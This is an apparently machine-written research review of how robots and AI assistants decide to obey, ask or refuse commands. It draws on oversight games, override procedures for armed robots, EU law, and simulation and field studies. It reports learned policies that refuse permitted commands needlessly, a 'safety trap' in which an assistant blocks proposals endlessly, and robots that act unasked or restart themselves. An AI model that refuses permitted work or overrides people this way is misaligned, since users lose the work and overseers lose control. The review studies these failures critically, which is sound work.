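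Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows. When the user knows only some of it, telling them more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the system, telling the user the exact version instead of only its first digit raises the average value from 1 to 1.33, and the assistant stops asking about one type of code. So how often a robot defers is a poor measure of how well it serves people.

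The best policy still loses 1 whenever older code runs on version 2.0, but the trade-off is worthwhile because it gains 3 on version 1.0. That is sensible for one user's files, since the same person bears the losses and gets the gains. With the boiling oil, the adult might get the gain and the child the loss.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to make a fast grasp when its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The grasp would topple the stack. The operator can't see the damage and thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard. A safe grasp is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. The robot predicts her approval, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so it makes the grasp without asking and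 the stack falls.

The failure disappears if the operator and the robot have agreed that the robot will ask only when it detects a hazard. Its question is then strong evidence of danger, so she stops the grasp. Without that agreement, she might learn from toppled stacks or from a question she at first ignores, but in both of Tong's scenarios at least one hazardous grasp goes ahead before she responds.

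A robot's questions must be rare to work as warnings. KnowNo asked for help in nearly every trial with toy food, so a question from it would be weak evidence of danger. Tong's model also leaves out two simple solutions, because its robot can only act or ask. A real robot could refuse the grasp or tell the operator that the bracket is broken.

Most of these results cover a single decision, whereas a household robot could weaken its owner's control gradually over years. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends games like the file-deletion one to many steps. It limits how far human control may erode over time and requires any agents the system creates to accept correction too.

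### Stopping an action and authorising a forbidden one

These theorems don't settle who should be allowed to stop a robot or make it do something its rules forbid. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a component for this purpose, the responsibility advisor. Arkin's group built it to accompany its ethical governor for armed robots, and it gives people far more power to stop an attack than to force one.

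One operator can stop an attack immediately from the console, without giving a reason. To authorise an attack that the governor has blocked, two people must each send a coded message, in the correct order. Ideally they are the operator and their immediate superior, and neither message may originate on the robot's own platform. The operator must first read and acknowledge every rule that the attack would violate. The system then reports the override to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that designers might be wise to leave out the option to authorise a blocked attack, so that the system could err only by not firing.

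The underlying logic is simpler than the procedure, because an override reverses whatever the governor decided:

| Governor's decision | Human override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No | The robot can't fire |
| Block | Yes | The robot can fire |
| Permit | No | The robot can fire |
| Permit | Yes | The robot can't fire |

Taken literally, this table could let the robot fire after an operator has told it to stop. Suppose the operator overrides the governor's permission to attack, and the governor then blocks the attack because a civilian has come close. The same override now reverses the block, so the robot can fire. The two-person check should catch this, but a separate stop signal that always prevents firing would be safer.

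Before each mission, the advisor also records who is responsible. It checks the operator's authorisation and when they were trained, and then the operator chooses a mission. The operator must accept each obligation to use force, one at a time, and each prohibition that has changed since their training. They then type their name to accept responsibility. The people who wrote the rules and those who translated them into code are responsible for their own parts. If the operator and their superior force through a forbidden attack, they take full responsibility, and the robot counts as an extension of the soldier.

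Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor by having an experimenter play a new user in two scenarios. The advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions, but the test couldn't show whether reading them leads to better decisions. A typed name shows that the operator accepted responsibility for an attack, but they may have had no means of judging it, for instance if the robot's map left out a hospital.

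Making a robot easier to stop than to authorise makes sense for weapons, because holding fire is usually the safer error. The rule only partly suits a household robot. Anyone in the kitchen should be able to stop the robot from setting off with a pan of oil, but once it is carrying the pan, a stop command should make it put the pan down somewhere safe instead of freezing. Requiring two people to approve a forbidden trip doesn't work for someone who lives alone, so a fixed prohibition is probably better there.

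### Approving the rules before contact is lost

An emergency stop is useless if the signal can't reach the robot. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, a US Navy research project, concerns uncrewed vessels that may operate for long periods far from their commander. Because distance limits the operator's control, people decide beforehand what a vessel must and must not do. The software then checks that the mission orders are well formed and consistent in meaning.

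The method depends on keeping the orders simple enough to check. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS AUV Workbench* describes a mission as a finite state machine, a fixed set of phases with rules for moving between them. If a mission has ten phases and each can end in success, failure or a violated constraint, there are 30 transitions, and an operator can check them all before the vessel leaves. Nobody could check a neural network's responses this way. The control system has three layers, modelled on the chain of command on a naval ship.

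With this approach, the human has the last word before the vessel sets off. The vessel then defers to that decision, which could be wrong by the time it applies. Exhaustive testing covers the mission's logic but not the vessel's sensors, so a vessel that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship could follow every approved transition and still attack the wrong target. The project has demonstrated the approach in simulated missions, which can show that the logic works but not how often people will forget to include a situation in the mission.

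A household could use the same idea when an owner gives an order and leaves the room. The owner might approve a rule that the robot should put a hot pan on the back of the worktop if a child comes within two metres.

### When people disagree

These designs mostly assume one user or one chain of command, but two adults in a kitchen may give opposite orders. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which two robots acting for different people need the same thing. In its airport scenario, one robot is pushing Alice, an athlete with an injured leg, and another is pushing Bob, an elderly man who is late for his flight. If both robots need the only available lift, they have to decide who goes first.

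Each person's phone stores an ethical profile that records how strongly they want their robot to act in certain ways in a given setting. Users also enter their current circumstances, such as being injured or elderly. The robots use this information to work out how acceptable each outcome would be to their users, and exchange offers until they agree or the negotiation fails.

Memon and colleagues ran the system on pairs of real robots, which agreed in more than 73% of scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average. That is fast enough for a queue at a lift, but someone walking towards a hot pan would cover almost a metre in that time. In the remaining quarter or so of scenarios, the robots would need another rule, such as first come, first served. Even when the robots agree, Alice and Bob may not consider the result fair. The system also relies on what people report about themselves, so Bob could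 gain an advantage by exaggerating how urgently he needs the lift.

Negotiation is a poor way to decide whether to carry oil past a child, because she has no profile and no robot to bargain for her. Memon and colleagues separate rules set by authorities, which the robots must obey, from personal preferences, which they may negotiate. The child's safety belongs with the rules. Two adults can negotiate over which end of the table gets the pan, but their agreement on a route past the child isn't consent on her behalf.

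A robot may need different rules for commands to stop and commands to proceed despite a risk. One person's objection should be enough to stop a hazardous action, if the robot can stop safely. The robot should proceed with a risky action only if everyone who would bear the risk consents, or someone entitled to decide for them does. A parent might accept a small risk on their child's behalf, but a guest should not be able to.

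### What EU law requires

EU law protects the human's ability to stop a machine more clearly than their ability to make it obey. Article 14 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
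- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Cutting power to the arm of the robot with the oil would not meet the requirement for a safe state if the pan then fell. Article 14 generally requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

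These duties do not apply yet. The Act set starting dates of August 2026 and August 2027 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Carrying pans isn't a listed use, so Article 14 won't automatically cover a kitchen robot.

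The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is more directly relevant to robots and applies from 20 January 2027. Most machines must have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. It must work in every operating mode and halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks. Releasing the stop device may allow a restart but must not trigger one. A robot that stopped on command and then resumed by itself, as MCAS did, would break this rule.

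The regulation also covers machines that learn or operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must not let them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. This record could help investigators work out why a robot refused or ignored a command, much as the responsibility advisor's log would show who authorised an attack.

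Neither law clearly settles whether a person may force a robot to do something it has refused. Article 14 lets overseers reverse an AI system's output, and a refusal is arguably an output. On that reading, the adult could insist that the robot carry the oil past the child. But the article's stated purpose for oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which makes it a weak basis for forcing a dangerous action. A manufacturer could reasonably let the adult disregard the refusal and carry the pan themselves, without making the robot do it.

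## Fixed, adaptive and learned rules tested on the same commands

A small calculation shows how much the choice of decision rule can matter. Suppose 30% of the commands given to a robot are dangerous, and an alarm flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. The robot gets 100 penalty points for harm, 10 for a needless refusal and 4 for asking a question, which the person answers correctly 90% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and in most kitchens a smaller share of commands would be dangerous.

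If the alarm sounds, the chance that the command is dangerous is 0.24/0.38, or 63%. If it stays silent, the chance is 0.06/0.62, or 9.7%. A robot with a cut-off of 0.5 therefore refuses when the alarm sounds and obeys otherwise. The cut-off derived from costs is 10/110, or 9.1%, so a robot that uses it refuses everything. The average costs per command are:

| Rule | Harm | Needless refusals | Questions | Total |
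|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey everything | 30.00 | 0 | 0 | 30.00 |
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 6.00 | 1.40 | 0 | 7.40 |
| Cut-off derived from costs | 0 | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 |
| Refuse on an alarm, otherwise ask | 0.60 | 1.96 | 2.48 | 5.04 |

Derner proves a general rule that asking is the better choice only when the loss from asking, plus the expected loss from mistakes after the answer, is less than the expected loss from the best immediate action. When the alarm is silent, the average loss is 9.7 for obeying, 9.0 for refusing and 5.9 for asking, so the robot should ask. When the alarm sounds, asking has a higher average loss than refusing (10.7 versus 3.7) because a wrong answer would probably let a dangerous command through.

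An adaptive cut-off can't match the loss of 5.04 here. The alarm has only two states, so moving the cut-off only switches the robot between the first three rules, and any sensible adjustment gives a loss between 7.00 and 7.40. Adaptation would help more if homes differed. If 5% of commands were dangerous in half of all homes and 55% in the other half, the average would still be 30%. A robot that knew its kind of home could refuse only on an alarm in the safer homes, for a loss of 2.9, and refuse everything in the others, for a loss of 4.5. The average of 3.7 is lower than the loss from asking in every home. But the robot would have to learn how dangerous its home was, and few owners would keep a robot that refused everything.

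The advantage of asking also depends on the penalty for each question and on the person's answers. The last rule's loss is 2.56 plus 0.62 times the penalty for a question, so it does worse than refusing everything once that penalty exceeds about 7.2. At a penalty of 8, its loss is 7.5, more than with either cut-off. If a tired supervisor approves every request, the loss is 9.9 even at the original penalty, and the robot would do better never to ask.

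### Refusing simulated commands

The Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym (EED Gym), a simulator that Kuzmenko and Shvai published in December 2025, provides the most direct comparison of fixed, trust-dependent and learned rules for refusing commands. At each step, a simulated person gives a command with some true risk. The robot receives that risk plus a random error, along with the person's current trust, mood and personality. It then complies, refuses, asks a question or makes a counter-proposal. Asking a question halves the standard deviation of the error in the next estimate. If the standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance that the robot estimates a command with a true risk of 0.7 to be below a cut-off of 0.5 falls from 16% to 2%.

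If the robot obeys a risky command, harm follows with a probability that depends on the simulated person's personality. Trust then changes according to the formula:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + a × (safe outcome) − b × (harm) + c × (explained refusal)

Each term in brackets is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the share of trust that fades at each step. The formula has no penalty for a needless refusal. An explained refusal raises trust even if the command was harmless.

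Kuzmenko and Shvai based the trust model on a survey of 54 people, mostly from Ukraine and with an average age of 22. Each participant read ten short scenarios in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky order, such as lifting a crate stacked above the robot's rated capacity. The robot either obeyed, refused with empathy ("I'm worried this is unsafe") or refused constructively by offering something safer, such as fetching a dolly. Participants saw one randomly chosen response per scenario and rated it from 1 to 7. Obeying scored 2.84 for trust, the empathic refusal 6.11 and the constructive refusal 6.20.

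The survey is good evidence that people say they prefer a robot that refuses obviously dangerous orders. It only weakly supports the claim in the paper's abstract that constructive refusals earn the most trust, because a gap of 0.09 with about 180 ratings per response could easily be chance. The bigger problem is that every order was risky, so nobody rated a needless refusal. Nobody rated a plain "no" either, although the simulator's penalty for one supposedly comes from these ratings. Kuzmenko and Shvai acknowledge that they modelled people's reactions to questions and counter-proposals without observing them.

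They then ran four simple rules and one learned policy for 100 episodes each. The learned policy used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward rose with progress on the task and fell with harm and refusals, and harm had the largest weight.

| Rule | Unsafe compliance | Refusals per episode | Refusals that were justified | Trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
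| Always comply | 70.2% | 0 | – | 0.16 |
| Fixed cut-off | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% | 0.26 |
| Cut-off that depends on trust and mood | 25.9% | 10.7 | 86% | 0.42 |
| Rule fitted to the survey ratings | 24.9% | 10.8 | 87% | 0.52 |
| Learned policy | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% | 0.98 |

Adjusting the cut-off to trust and mood prevented no extra harm. The rule that does this also chooses between empathic and constructive wording for its refusals, which probably explains its higher trust score.

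The learned policy caused far less harm, but it refused almost twice as often and made about four needless refusals per episode, compared with one for the fixed cut-off. It was hardly better at recognising which commands to refuse, with both scoring 0.75 on F1. This score combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of commands warranting refusal that the robot refused.

These figures suggest how the learned policy avoided harm. "Unsafe compliance" counts only the risky commands that the robot obeyed and that then did damage. Obeying everything scores 70.2%, so the fixed cut-off's score of 25.8% means that it let through about 37% of risky commands. Its F1 score implies nearly the same figure. The learned policy refused roughly 72% of the commands it should have refused and obeyed fewer than 1% of the risky ones, so it must have met most of the rest with a question or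 a counter-proposal. The threshold rules, as described, never use either response.

The fixed rule was also a weak baseline, because its default cut-off of 0.5 is too high for a simulator that penalizes harm much more than needless refusal. With a lower cut-off, the rule would have refused more often and caused less harm. Kuzmenko and Shvai report no fixed rule that refuses 19 times per episode, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the safety came from learning and how much from refusing more.

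### Unfamiliar people and fewer options

In a second set of runs, Kuzmenko and Shvai compared several versions of the learned policy. One had a memory of earlier steps, one had a mask that removed the option to comply when the risk was high, and another was trained with a budget for harm. They also retrained the standard version without some of its inputs, actions or rewards. The stress tests used three personalities absent from training, under changed conditions such as much noisier risk estimates or a 95% chance that obeying a risky command does damage.

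| Learned policy | Unsafe compliance, training conditions | Unsafe compliance, stress tests | Refusals per episode, stress tests | Trust, stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 9.9% | 27.9 | 0.46 |
| With memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 25.5 | 0.56 |
| With mask | 1.3% | 8.3% | 31.2 | 0.58 |
| With harm budget | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.1 | 0.46 |
| Standard, no questions or counter-proposals | 5.0% | 12.5% | 19.3 | 0.36 |
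| Standard, no information on mood | 3.1% | 12.0% | 18 | 0.29 |
| Standard, no reward term for trust | 1.2% | 8.4% | 30.8 | 0.54 |

The first four policies caused about five to seven times as much harm in the stress tests as in training, and they also refused more often. These averages may hide worse results in some settings. Obeying a risky command does damage 10% of the time in one stress setting and 95% of the time in another. Because the measure counts only actual damage, a robot that made the same decisions in both would be scored as causing 9.5 times as much harm in the second.

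Nobody has published how learned and threshold rules compare in these stress tests. The paper gives no stress results for the threshold rules, and Kuzmenko and Shvai's project page labels the only results for those rules as coming from training conditions. So comparing the 8.3–11.4% with the fixed cut-off's 25.8% doesn't show that learned rules remain safer in unfamiliar conditions. Noise would hurt a fixed cut-off too, as the earlier calculation showed.

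Removing questions and counter-proposals hurt the robot's judgement most, lowering its F1 score in training conditions from 0.81 to 0.46. The policy still obeyed few risky commands, so the low score implies that about 70% of its refusals were needless. The robot faced the same problem as the one in the opening calculation, where the best rule without questions was to refuse everything. Its unsafe compliance rate was still only 5.0%, compared with 25% for the threshold rules, so the extra options don't explain the whole difference between learned and fixed rules.

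A robot can also get a perfect score for avoiding harm while getting nothing done. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) describes a game in which a person proposes actions and an assistant obeys or disobeys. The assistant gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless one. If no available action leads to the person's goal, the assistant can keep blocking harmful proposals and collecting points forever, which the paper calls a safety trap. In the kitchen, the adult might propose one route past the child after another while the robot earned a point for each refusal and the pan stayed on the stove. The robot could escape the trap if it were able to propose moving the child's toys first, but the game allows only obeying and disobeying. The paper offers the game as a test bed and does not compare any rules in it.

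### Claims that the tables don't support

Kuzmenko and Shvai give this formula for the cut-off that depends on trust and mood:

cut-off = 0.5 + c₁ × (1 − trust) + c₂ × (1 − mood)

They write that low trust or a bad mood raises the cut-off, "biasing toward refusal". But the robot refuses when the estimated risk exceeds the cut-off, so a higher cut-off means fewer refusals. Suppose the coefficients for trust and mood are both 0.2. With full trust and a good mood, the cut-off is 0.5 and the robot refuses a command with a risk of 0.6. If trust falls to 0.2 and mood to 0.5, the cut-off rises to 0.76 and the robot obeys the same command.

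The formula, rather than the sentence, may be correct. An owner who already distrusts the robot is more likely to switch off its checks after another needless refusal, which justifies a higher penalty for such refusals. Doubling that penalty from 10 to 20, with harm at 100, raises the cut-off from 0.09 to 0.17. But the formula makes the robot more obedient when the adult is angry, even though the child is in just as much danger. The results don't show which direction the software used, since the fixed and trust-dependent rules refused almost equally often.

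The paper's tables show unsafe compliance of 1.3% in training conditions and 8.3% under stress with masking, although the abstract also states that masking eliminates it. This is probably because a mask based on a noisy risk estimate misses dangerous commands that look safe, just as a threshold does.

Even the mask's lead over the other policies is doubtful. Dropping the trust term from the reward, with no mask, gave almost the same results (1.2% and 8.4%). The standard policy's score differed more between the first comparison (0.5%) and the second (1.7%) than the masked and unmasked versions differed from each other.

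Removing questions and counter-proposals hurt safety the most, but removing information on mood hurt trust more. Under stress, trust fell to 0.29 without information on mood, compared with 0.36 without questions and counter-proposals. Kuzmenko and Shvai write on their project page that removing questions and counter-proposals hurt both safety and trust the most, which doesn't match these trust figures.

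Because people can rely on a robot too much, Kuzmenko and Shvai consider trust balanced at about 0.7, give or take 0.1. By that standard, the learned policies' scores of 0.94 to 0.99 in training conditions are too high, although the tables present higher trust as better. The 0.7 is also only the average of the survey's trust ratings, and it would have been lower if more of the survey's stories had shown a robot obeying a dangerous order.

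### Eight rules for written instructions

In November 2026, Derner compared a wider range of rules on the same written instructions. A language model classified each instruction ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then scored its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. Derner's gate combined these answers into probabilities and chose to execute, ask or refuse, using the penalties described earlier. He fitted the gate to 432 household instructions and left it unchanged for the tests. These used 441 other household instructions, 181 for two new robots (an assembly arm and a delivery robot), and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. Average penalties per 100 instructions, across three small language models with and without a reasoning step, were:

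| Rule | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derner's gate | 27.7 | 5.2 | 12.0 |
| Conformal set: act if one classification remains plausible | 39.9 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Single cut-off on the likeliest classification, otherwise ask | 36.7 | 7.7 | 11.7 |
| Fuzzy rules | 38.2 | 18.3 | 11.7 |
| Yes/no questions in a fixed order | 47.7 | 39.7 | 31.3 |
| TRUST-NAV's own weights and thresholds | 60.1 | 17.1 | 19.3 |
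| Model told the penalties | 57.3 | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| Model simply told to choose | 82.7 | 30.8 | 40.2 |

The gate was clearly best on household instructions like those used to fit it. On other instructions, it did not differ significantly from the conformal set or the single cut-off, which Derner had fitted to the same data as the gate. A simple threshold with the option to ask can therefore do about as well as a more elaborate rule. The gate also needs eleven answers from the model for each decision, compared with one when the model is told the penalties.

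Hardly any of these rules executed unsafe instructions, so they differed mostly in how often they asked or refused needlessly. Across 852 decisions on unsafe instructions, the gate refused 849 times and asked the other three times. Even a language model that wrote the robot's plan with no separate gate executed only three unsafe instructions.

That result seems to conflict with Grover's robot arm, whose controller attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials. The models and tasks differed, but a more likely explanation is that Derner's models were given written safety rules and could refuse, while Grover's controller had an exit only for goals it could not achieve. The controller's logs support this explanation, since harm came up in three of 464 calls to the model, and each time the next sentence returned to the task. In one trial, the model's output said to consider safety and dosage before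 proceeding, but it never did so. If this explanation is right, a robot needs an option to refuse before a better decision rule can help.

Derner also shows how sharply a cut-off can change a robot's behaviour. One version of the gate used only the ten votes. To turn them into probabilities, it added a small allowance, ν, to the count for each of the four classifications, so ten votes for "clear" gave:

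P(clear) = (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

With Derner's penalties, the robot executes an instruction that received ten votes for "clear" only if ν is below 5/12 (about 0.417). The household data gave a ν of 0.447 for one model without a reasoning step, so this version asked about every such instruction. For the new robots, all 42 of those instructions really were clear. The penalty was 27.1 per 100 instructions, compared with 9.4 for telling the same model to choose. With the next lower value of ν that Derner tried, 0.398, the penalty would have been 3.9. The opening calculation is similarly sensitive, since a chance of 9.7% against a cut-off of 9.1% makes the robot refuse everything.

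Adding the model's graded scores to its votes solved this problem and cut the average penalty from 37.4 to 25.1 on the household data used to fit the gate. On the same data, none of the other decision rules that Derner tried did better than the gate's own rule when given the same estimate, partly because the gate's rule minimises exactly the penalty that Derner measured. On TRUST-NAV, though, two of the other rules did slightly better, at 10.8 and 11.4 compared with 12.0 for the gate's rule.

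The penalty for asking a question affected the ranking, as in the opening calculation. When Derner halved the penalties for asking, the conformal set had a clearly lower overall penalty than the gate for the new robots, at 4.8 compared with 8.7. The gate's overall penalty rose from 5.2 to 8.7 even though the penalties for asking had fallen. With accurate probabilities, that could happen only by chance, so the gate's estimates of its own uncertainty were probably inaccurate in the new settings.

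Derner's test covered only written decisions. No robot carried out any plan, and scripted replies stood in for people. For unsafe instructions, the scripted reply was just a confirmation ("Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead."), and the gate still approved none of them. A real person might explain, lie or rephrase the order.

### Asking people for help with a real robot

Banik and Hovakimyan's comparison of Flip-Team and an error threshold also used a simulated human. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with real people, but it concerned a robot that gets stuck, not one that receives a dangerous order. Twenty participants supervised Spot, a four-legged robot, while it explored an outdoor site. They also had to check photographs of objects it had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time. When it needed help, they could guide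 it by placing a waypoint on a map.

Each participant completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one with no alerts, one with alerts from fixed thresholds and one with alerts from a learned policy. The fixed thresholds triggered a request for help if the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds. The learned policy was trained on simulated missions and also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add.

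| Measure | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy explored 14% more ground than the fixed thresholds, with 37% fewer alerts. All the differences between those two columns are statistically significant. Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions. It was slightly higher with the fixed thresholds, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to people easily understanding why a stopped robot would call for help.

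A simulation in the same study helps explain the improvement. Jiang and colleagues added a rule that applied fixed cut-offs to the learned predictions. The robot asked for help if its expected progress without help was below 0.2 and the expected benefit of help was above 0.2. With simulated expert helpers, the robot explored 199 m² under the original thresholds, 219 m² under the new cut-offs and 232 m² under the full learned policy. With simulated novices, the figures were 190, 205 and 217 m². Nearly 60% of the gain came from applying simple cut-offs to better predictions. In Derner's household results, better probabilities also helped his gate more than any change of decision rule did.

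A missed alert in this study reduced the mapped area by only a few square metres, so the results don't show that a robot near a child should ask less often. When the robot was struggling, the learned policy was also less likely to call for help if it expected the help to achieve little. That makes sense for a robot stuck in a tunnel, which loses only time by trying again alone. But a kitchen robot that has learned its owner gives careless answers about the child should leave the pan on the stove and turn the burner off, because if it carried on without asking, nobody would catch its mistake.
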